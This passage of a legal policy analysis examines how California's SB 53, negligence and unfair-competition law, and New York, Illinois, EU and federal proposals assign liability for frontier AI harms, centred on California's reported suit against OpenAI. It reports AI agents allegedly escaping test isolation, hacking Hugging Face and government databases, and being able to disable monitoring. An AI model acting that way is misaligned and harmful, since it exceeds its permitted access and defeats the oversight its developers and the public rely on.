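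Other companies' frameworks may also be evidence of what reasonable care requires. If most large developers isolate their hacking tests from the internet, a court could consider that practice when setting the standard, but it would not be conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without weather radios, Judge Hand held that an entire industry may have been slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer could therefore be found negligent even if its safeguards matched everyone else's. A developer that broke a promise in its framework could still defeat a negligence claim by showing that the promise went beyond what reasonable care required.

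The legislature's findings might also influence a court. They refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which resembles Judge Hand's comparison of the burden of precautions with the risk of harm. The findings are not binding, but a claimant could cite them as a sign that legislators expected courts to keep requiring care.

A stronger argument would be that breaking SB 53 is itself careless. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant failed to use due care if four things are true:

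- the defendant violated a statute;
- the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
- the harm came from the kind of event the statute was meant to prevent;
- the injured person belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect.

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant can rebut the presumption of negligence by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

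A failure to publish a transparency report would rarely satisfy the second condition, because a missing document does not usually injure anyone. Skipping a promised safeguard is more likely to satisfy it. If a developer promised a working shutdown procedure in its framework and let it lapse, the breach of SB 53 could be a direct cause of the harm. The developer would probably reply that SB 53 exists to prevent catastrophes, so an accident that injured two people was not the kind of event legislators had in mind. It could also object that the statute only required it to keep its own commitments, and that a company's own document should not set the legal standard of care. No court appears to have ruled on either objection.

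A promise can also support a claim for misrepresentation. The claimant must usually show that the developer made a false statement of fact and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A hospital that chose a model because its developer promised continuous monitoring might succeed. Reliance would be very hard to prove for a company that had never heard of the framework before a model broke into its servers. Vague statements such as "safety is our priority" rarely support a claim, which gives developers another reason to prefer them. Investors who bought shares because of a false safety claim might sue under securities law. SB 53's rule that a fall in share value is not damage to property applies only for the act's own purposes.

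The Lines complaint includes a related claim, negligent undertaking. A person who takes on a task meant to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if the law did not require it. A claimant could argue that a developer takes on such a task when it publishes a plan to contain its models. But announcing a plan may not be the same as undertaking it, and courts usually ask whether the careless performance increased the danger or led someone else to rely on it.

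Private parties may be able to enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL forbids "unlawful" business practices, and California courts let claimants base a claim on a violation of almost any other law, even one that gives them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking statute whose private right of action Congress had repealed. A customer could cite that decision to argue that a violation of SB 53 is an unlawful practice.

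Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's civil penalty, and a court might infer that legislators wanted nobody else to enforce the act. But a private claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) does not seek that penalty. The claimant must have lost money or property, and can obtain only an injunction or the return of what the business took, not damages for an injury. The injunction could matter most, since SB 53 gives courts no power to order a developer to follow its framework. District attorneys can also bring UCL claims, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The UCL might therefore give local prosecutors a role that SB 53 denies them, though this route is as untested as other claims under general law.

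The UCL also covers some statements that SB 53 exempts. SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, whereas the UCL's ban on "fraudulent" practices requires no intent to deceive. A prosecutor has to show only that the public was likely to be misled, not that anyone relied on the statement. The act's wording suggests that SB 53's exception does not limit the UCL, because the exception provides only that "this subdivision does not apply", and section 5(c) preserves other duties. A developer could still argue that legislators meant the exception to protect honest mistakes under other laws too.

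### California's suit against OpenAI

California chose general law for its first case over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had been involved from the start and had opened a formal investigation by early September 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. That month Bonta said he was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November.

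The state filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants not yet named. The complaint, as published by the California Department of Justice, alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known they could escape, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only days after the attack, when Hugging Face told it what had happened.

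The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. International Business Times UK reports an allegation that the agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted by CBS News. He appears to mean the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted to his office, not all of which were confirmed attacks.

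The state pleads all these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them. The claim about the 80 losses of control should be relatively easy to check, since it rests on what OpenAI told the state. The allegation that a culture of "growth and rapid model development" caused the attack will be much harder to prove and will probably depend on internal messages.

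#### Unfair competition and public nuisance

In its UCL claim, the state mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The first allegation resembles a disclosure duty more than liability for harm, because the state could win on it by showing that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead people, without showing that a false assurance caused the attack.

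The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. The classic examples are a polluted river and a blocked road, but in 2017 a California appeals court also upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. The state argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

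This theory suits a risk that has not yet caused mass harm. But OpenAI could reply that lead paint was on the walls of many thousands of homes, whereas most internet users never noticed its agents. The state will need to persuade the court that people who have not been attacked face a real and substantial danger. OpenAI could also argue that testing a model's hacking ability in private protects the public, because the alternative is to release it untested. The state would answer that it objects to how OpenAI ran the tests.

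#### What the state wants

The state asks for civil penalties, court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement of profits from the alleged misconduct. Disgorgement means giving up gains, whether or not they match anyone's loss. The state does not ask for damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

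The penalties are up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named companies, the total would be $400,000. Misleading statements could bring much larger penalties, because courts can count each time a company made one as a separate violation. In a 2022 case over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis. Counting this way might also produce a large sum here, but the state would first have to show which statements were misleading and how many times OpenAI repeated them.

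A court order may be the most important remedy. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, monitor agents while they act, or admit outside inspectors. OpenAI might argue that it has already strengthened its safeguards and no order is necessary, but the state can point to OpenAI's own October report of agents that could disable its monitoring.

#### Whether the complaint uses SB 53

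The state does not appear to be seeking a penalty under SB 53, since the complaint's caption names only the UCL and the nuisance statute. The UCL can borrow other laws, so the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 in its UCL claim, but press accounts do not report that it does. The Los Angeles Times describes the claim as one about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, which are the parts of the UCL that do not depend on another statute.

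The state probably left SB 53 out of its suit because of the law's limits. A claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would have been awkward, because the state's emergency services office had already said that OpenAI did not have to report it. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would have raised the disputes over wording that followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The state also wanted court orders requiring OpenAI to change its conduct, which it could get only under other laws. But for now it has given up the chance of larger penalties, since SB 53's maximum per violation is 400 times the UCL's. It may be able to add an SB 53 claim later if documents from the case show a clear breach.

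According to Shopifreaks, when Bonta cleared OpenAI's change of corporate structure in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. The state might also have used that agreement, because a promise in a signed agreement with the state is easier to enforce than one in a framework the company can rewrite. The caption does not list breach of contract, so this suit does not seem to rest on that agreement.

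#### OpenAI's reply and the current stage

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state had singled the company out for an industry-wide problem. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

If other developers had similar escapes, that may suggest reasonable precautions could not have prevented them. It may equally suggest that the danger was well known, which would help the state prove the attack was foreseeable. A defendant usually cannot avoid liability just because the state has not sued others who did the same thing.

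The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. A judge can resolve this dispute more easily than most of the others, by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI sent.

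No court has ruled on any of the claims. In the latest public development, in late November, Bonta wrote in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI may ask the judge to dismiss one or both claims before any trial. A ruling on the nuisance claim would show whether general law can restrain dangerous AI testing before anyone is hurt.

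### Whether the fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure

The suit also shows how combining disclosure with liability could discourage disclosure. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including the admission about losing control, the October report on disabled monitoring, and a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise publishing less.

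SB 53 limits how far a company can act on that advice, because the company must still publish its framework, summarise its risk assessments and report critical safety incidents. But much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack came from disclosures that SB 53 did not require, and fear of lawsuits is most likely to reduce disclosures of that kind. That fear could also affect what employees write down. An engineer who expects a memo about a weak safeguard to appear in court may raise the problem in conversation instead, where it is easier to forget.

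Silence also carries legal risk, because a company that hides a known danger may face a claim for failing to warn, and its earlier reassurances may become misleading. The state complains at length about OpenAI's lack of transparency. It is therefore hard to say whether this lawsuit will make developers more or less open. Comparing what the large developers publish about their testing in 2027 with what they published in 2026 might help answer this, but new laws in other states would make the suit's effect hard to isolate.

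The law can protect candour without giving up liability. California prevents claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. This rule does not apply in strict product liability cases. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air accidents out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence.

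SB 53 has no such protection. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its copy. California could bar claimants from using a prompt report of a near miss to prove fault, but still let them use the underlying logs and testimony. The protection should not cover public frameworks or safety claims, because a company would have less reason to keep its promises if they could never be used against it in court.

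## How New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress combine disclosure and liability

A legislature that regulates frontier developers must decide who sets the safety standard, who checks that developers meet it, and who pays if a model causes harm. In SB 53, California let each developer set its own standard, left most of the checking to the Attorney General and outsiders, and left compensation for harm to general law. New York adopted nearly the same design, and Illinois added mandatory audits. The European Union (EU) gave a regulator the power to find a developer's safeguards inadequate. Some American legislators have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits in return for disclosure, while others want a federal duty of care.

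| Law or proposal | What developers disclose | Conduct required beyond their own promises | Who checks | Maximum penalty or main sanction | Effect on liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Framework, transparency reports, incidents, ownership | No safety standard | A state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None, and existing claims survive |
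| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from 2027 | Much the same, plus audit results | A yearly independent audit from 2028 | Outside auditors and the Attorney General | Civil penalty | General law still decides who pays |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Framework, model reports and serious incidents, mainly to the regulator | Testing, reducing systemic risk, cybersecurity | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the act, though a separate directive covers defective products |
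| Immunity bills (the federal RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444), not enacted | Model documentation, or a safety protocol and transparency report | None, but reckless developers lose protection | A court, once someone sues | Loss of immunity | Blocks many claims |
| House FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | Framework, reports and incidents | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Emergency order suspending or restricting a model | Works mainly through regulators |
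| Senate draft of September 2026, not introduced | Proof of reasonable precautions, on request | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Commerce Department and federal courts | A block on a model's release | No reported new claim for victims |

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that used much of the California text but kept several of his provisions. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026.

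The compromise on New York's RAISE Act removed the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let the state challenge a developer's decision to release a model even if the developer had followed its own framework. The compromise also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California had made much the same concessions between SB 1047 and SB 53.

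The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's law, uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also requires a large developer to publish a framework on the same ten subjects and comply with it. But the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and California's legislators removed a similar phrase from SB 53. Because New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", the requirement for detail might let the state challenge a framework for being too vague, though not for being too weak.

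New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. SB 53 leaves open whether a developer could do so in California.

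However, New York copied California's four categories of incident, so stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If New York's officials read the category for deceptive models as narrowly as California's seem to, a developer would not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

#### A regulator with its own list

New York's law differs most from SB 53 in creating a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners and the people who will answer the office's questions. Developers renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office. If a developer files nothing or doesn't correct false information, the office can hold a hearing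 and then impose a penalty of $1,000 a day without going to court.

The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed. In California, outsiders have had to work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

The office can also make rules. Under the act, these might require developers to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. The office could therefore ask what caused an escape and what warnings came before it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to explain either. It is less clear that the office could require a particular safeguard, because its rules must implement the act, which mainly requires developers to publish, report and keep their promises.

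New York follows California closely on liability. The act creates no private right of action and preserves existing rights and remedies. It adds that a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. For instance, if a customer used a model to attack a bank, the developer could try to blame the customer. This provision seems to preserve a defence developers already have under general law, and it doesn't protect them from being sued.

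New York's higher penalty for repeated violations makes little difference to the largest companies. Three violations could cost a developer $7 million in New York and $3 million in California.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, does more to check developers' compliance. It is the first American law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The state House passed it by 110 votes to none (Carahsoft, *Illinois SB 315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

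The other duties largely follow California's and New York's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The 72-hour reports go directly to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

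SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay gives developers time to prepare and auditors time to learn the work, but models may change a great deal before the act requires any audits.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the new requirement as a "compliance audit", in which an auditor checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do. If a developer promised to keep its hacking tests off the internet, an auditor could examine the network and the logs and find that the isolation failed, even if nobody outside the company had noticed. If the developer had promised only to "consider appropriate isolation", it would pass as long as the auditor found a record of a meeting at which staff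 considered it.

An audit can make a specific promise much harder to break, but it does little to strengthen a weak one. A favourable audit could even make a weak framework look better than it is. Illinois could reduce that risk by having auditors report how much of a framework was specific enough to test.

The act also sets rules on the auditor's access and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Under California's AB 1405, by contrast, a developer can commission an audit and keep a bad result private. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", and a developer will probably use one framework for all of them. If an audit published in Illinois found that the developer had not followed that framework, California's Attorney General would have a good starting point for a case under SB 53.

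The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep the client, and with so few large developers, it could lose much of its business by losing one. Independence rules can forbid an auditor from owning shares in its client, but they can't entirely remove this pressure.

### How the European Union reviews frameworks

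The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. There is no minimum revenue. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the act has required these companies to:

- evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave;
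- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55's duties apply whatever a company has promised. A developer could comply with SB 53 with an honest framework that covered the ten subjects and contained no safeguards, but it would break Article 55 if its models posed systemic risks it had done nothing to reduce.

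The duties are broad, so an EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet them. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They have to define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. They send the Commission's AI Office the framework and a report on each covered model when they release it.

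Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act and show the European Commission that its own approach is adequate.

#### Judging the safeguard instead of the promise

Developers in Europe therefore write their own frameworks too, but the Commission can treat a framework as evidence of compliance rather than the limit of the company's obligations. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the difference. Under SB 53, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's table made long-range autonomy a condition of the safeguards. A European regulator could ask whether OpenAI's monitoring reduced the model's systemic risk enough, and OpenAI could not end that inquiry by adding a condition to its framework.

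Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, appoint experts and evaluate a model itself, through a programming interface or the source code if necessary. It can require a company to mitigate a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and it can restrict a model's availability. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

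Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally make developers assess and disclose their risks, and it presents Illinois's audits as the next step. This understates the EU's rules, because the Commission can inspect a model without waiting for an auditor hired by the developer, and it can object to the safeguards themselves.

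Europe's incident rules are also broader than California's. Under the code, a company should file a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is injured. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the code's description of a breach better than it fits most of SB 53's categories, though a company might dispute whether the duty covers a model it has not yet offered in Europe.

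The public sees less under the European system. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework and model reports, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI in February 2026 because it could read both the framework and the system card. If OpenAI had published only what the code requires, the group might have had too little to compare, and the public would have depended on the Commission to notice the problem.

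In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that legislators should start with compulsory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but it applies less to the European model, because Article 55 sets broad duties and leaves the details to a code that officials can revise. With such broad duties, however, a developer may not know what the Commission considers adequate until the Commission objects. The Commission may also lack the staff to challenge companies' judgement, and it has not had its powers long enough to show how strictly it will use them.

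### Europe's abandoned liability directive

The AI Act does not compensate victims. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to address part of that problem. The directive would have let victims ask a court to order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. In some cases, once a victim had proved that the company was at fault, the court would also have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

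The proposal would have made disclosure directly useful to victims, whose main difficulty is usually that the company holds the evidence. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

A revised EU directive on defective products keeps part of the idea. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. It imposes strict liability for defects. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses.

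But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data. A patient injured when a defective model shut down a hospital might have a claim, but a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law. Europe therefore has much stronger supervision than California but gives no new right to compensation to many of the businesses a rogue model might attack.

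### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a different combination in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act. It would protect an AI developer from civil suits over errors its product made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish:

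- a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model and what the model does badly;
- a model specification, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety.

The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's limits, and update these materials within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant way the product fails. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, committed fraud or knowingly misrepresented the product. The bill has not become law.

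In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham proposed a broader exchange of disclosure for liability protection when he filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. The bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", meaning disasters with mass casualties or at least $1 billion in property damage, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency reports.

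The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would also have let a developer meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Legislators passed SB 315 that year instead.

#### The case for the exchange

Supporters of immunity can argue that lawsuits may discourage candour. A duty to disclose can force a developer to publish a document, but not to search hard for embarrassing facts. Immunity gives the developer an incentive to publish more, and legislators can withdraw it if the document is false.

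The RISE Act's limit to professional users strengthens this argument. A doctor examines the patient and decides whether to follow the model's advice. If the developer has disclosed that the model often misreads a certain kind of scan, the doctor may be able to prevent the error more easily than the developer can. Patients could still sue the doctor for malpractice, so doctors and their insurers would have a reason to avoid unreliable models. Developers would therefore still face some pressure from their customers to make models safer.

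#### The case against it

Critics object that granting immunity in exchange for disclosure removes the incentive that disclosure is supposed to support. In the earlier example, a $20 million safeguard prevents $24 million in expected harm. If publishing an accurate account of the danger brought immunity, the developer could publish the account, skip the safeguard and save $20 million. The people whom the model might hurt could do little about the danger, even though it would be public knowledge.

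This objection is much stronger against SB 3444 than against the RISE Act. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease did not choose the model or read its documentation, and they may have no professional between them and the developer. They could sue whoever misused the model, but a terrorist could rarely pay the damages, and when a model acts without human direction there may be nobody to sue but the developer.

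Both bills would still let victims sue reckless developers. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an honest risk assessment could become evidence against a developer that read it and did nothing. Developers would therefore have some incentive to act on the risks they disclose. But a developer that was merely careless would be protected from liability, and one that never investigated a danger could say it hadn't known about it. The exception might therefore discourage developers from investigating dangers, unless the law also required them to do so.

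Immunity for catastrophic harm also worsens the problem of developers' limited assets. SB 3444 would have excused a careless developer from paying even the part of the damage it could afford. Keeping prompt incident reports out of court would encourage candour with less harm to victims than immunity, since they would lose some evidence but keep their right to compensation.

Dean Ball has proposed both kinds of arrangement. His plan for certifying developers would protect them from some suits, but his draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), pairs disclosure with provisions to "clarify and reinforce the common law". So even someone who worries about lawsuits can see disclosure and liability as working together.

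### A federal duty of care

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, senators discussed a bill that would have gone further in regulating developers' conduct than any American frontier-AI law. The negotiators were Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their plan would have required companies with the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

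US senators were considering a proposal that would let the Commerce secretary ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering a power to block unsafe releases, and companies could contest a block in federal court. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

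The negotiators used the term "duty of care", but the reports describe a duty that the government would enforce and do not mention a new right for victims to sue. The Senate plan would have let an official ask about a developer's precautions before anyone was harmed. It would also have avoided SB 53's main weakness, because a developer could not have met the duty by promising little and keeping that promise.

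Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the senators' unreleased draft. By 29 September the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that the two parties did not yet agree and his committee could not consider a bill before the November election. There is no public sign that the senators introduced a bill afterwards. In November Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

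Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a broader draft, the Trump America AI Act, in March 2026. It would have made developers, and the businesses that use their systems, responsible for preventing foreseeable harm and liable if they failed (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). This draft is closer to the usual meaning of a duty of care because it connects the duty to liability and is not limited to catastrophes.

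#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal disclosure bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

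The bill defines a large developer by spending as well as revenue. A company would qualify with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. This test would probably include a heavily funded laboratory that sells very little, which SB 53's revenue test exempts. The bill also counts theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to deny that the July attack was reportable.

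The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI costs over the same period, would face a second check. Government-licensed verification organisations would assess whether a company's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed them. This addresses the problem of developers following weak frameworks, which Illinois's audits may not address.

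The bill's definition of adequacy is surprisingly permissive, however. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion in benefits and carries $36 million in expected harm, and a $20 million safeguard would remove $24 million of that harm. The model would pass without the safeguard because its benefits far exceed the risk. Under Judge Hand's test, the developer would be negligent because the safeguard costs less than the harm it would prevent. Regulations could demand more of verifiers, but legislators could fix the problem directly by making the test whether a developer had taken every precaution worth its cost.

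The bill would let the Commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. It would also require testing, public reports and outside evaluation, but the government would need a judge's approval to block a model, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would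 protect a company from a mistaken or political order, but it could delay action when a dangerous model is already spreading.

#### Bills that would make developers pay

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to impose liability directly for harm. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer civilly and criminally liable for hacking by its agents if the developer knew or had reason to know that they could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop the conduct.

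In a case like the July attack, knowledge would be easy to prove, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The dispute would be over whether OpenAI had isolated them well enough. A published warning would not be a sufficient defense, and it might help prove that the developer knew of the danger. The bill combines disclosure and liability in the opposite way from SB 3444. But its criminal penalties might make engineers more reluctant to put their doubts in writing.

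On 7 October, a House Democrat released another draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework on catastrophic risk the same day. Crowell & Moring say it would require prompt reports of serious incidents, including loss of control over agents.

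None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills from the current Congress expire when it ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump can still veto a bill, and said in September that existing powers were sufficient. He has instead encouraged the industry's "self-policing", including through a voluntary accord with developers on internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

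Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be one of the new House members. Crowell & Moring reports that he wants federal safety standards, independent verification and fines for developers that break the standards. These measures would restore much of what he gave up in California, but the firm's summary of his plans does not include a right for victims to sue.

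## Free-speech and federal pre-emption challenges

A state takes on more constitutional risk when it makes developers publish information than when it makes them pay for harm. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent, so a developer can challenge a disclosure duty as compelled speech. A negligence claim concerns the developer's conduct and rarely raises a compelled-speech issue. A developer may still argue that its model's output is speech. Character Technologies made this argument in the Florida chatbot case, but in May 2025 the judge declined to accept it at that stage. The argument would hardly help a developer whose model had broken into a hospital's computers.

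Pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, also threatens disclosure laws more than general liability. Members of Congress who want to displace state AI laws mostly target statutes written for AI, such as SB 53, and would leave at least some general law in place.

Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks is partly exposed to a free-speech challenge. Following a framework is conduct, which a state can usually regulate. But if a court struck down the duty to write and publish a framework, a developer could avoid the duty to follow one by not having one.

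### The tests for compelled speech

When a government dictates what a company says, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Commercial speech has less protection, so a state defending a disclosure law tries to show that the speech is commercial. California did this when business groups challenged its climate-reporting laws. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal Chamber v. Randolph CD Cal* (2025), the state admitted that strict scrutiny presumptively applies to compelled speech and never argued that its laws would survive it.

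| Test | When courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The duty reasonably relates to a legitimate purpose and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
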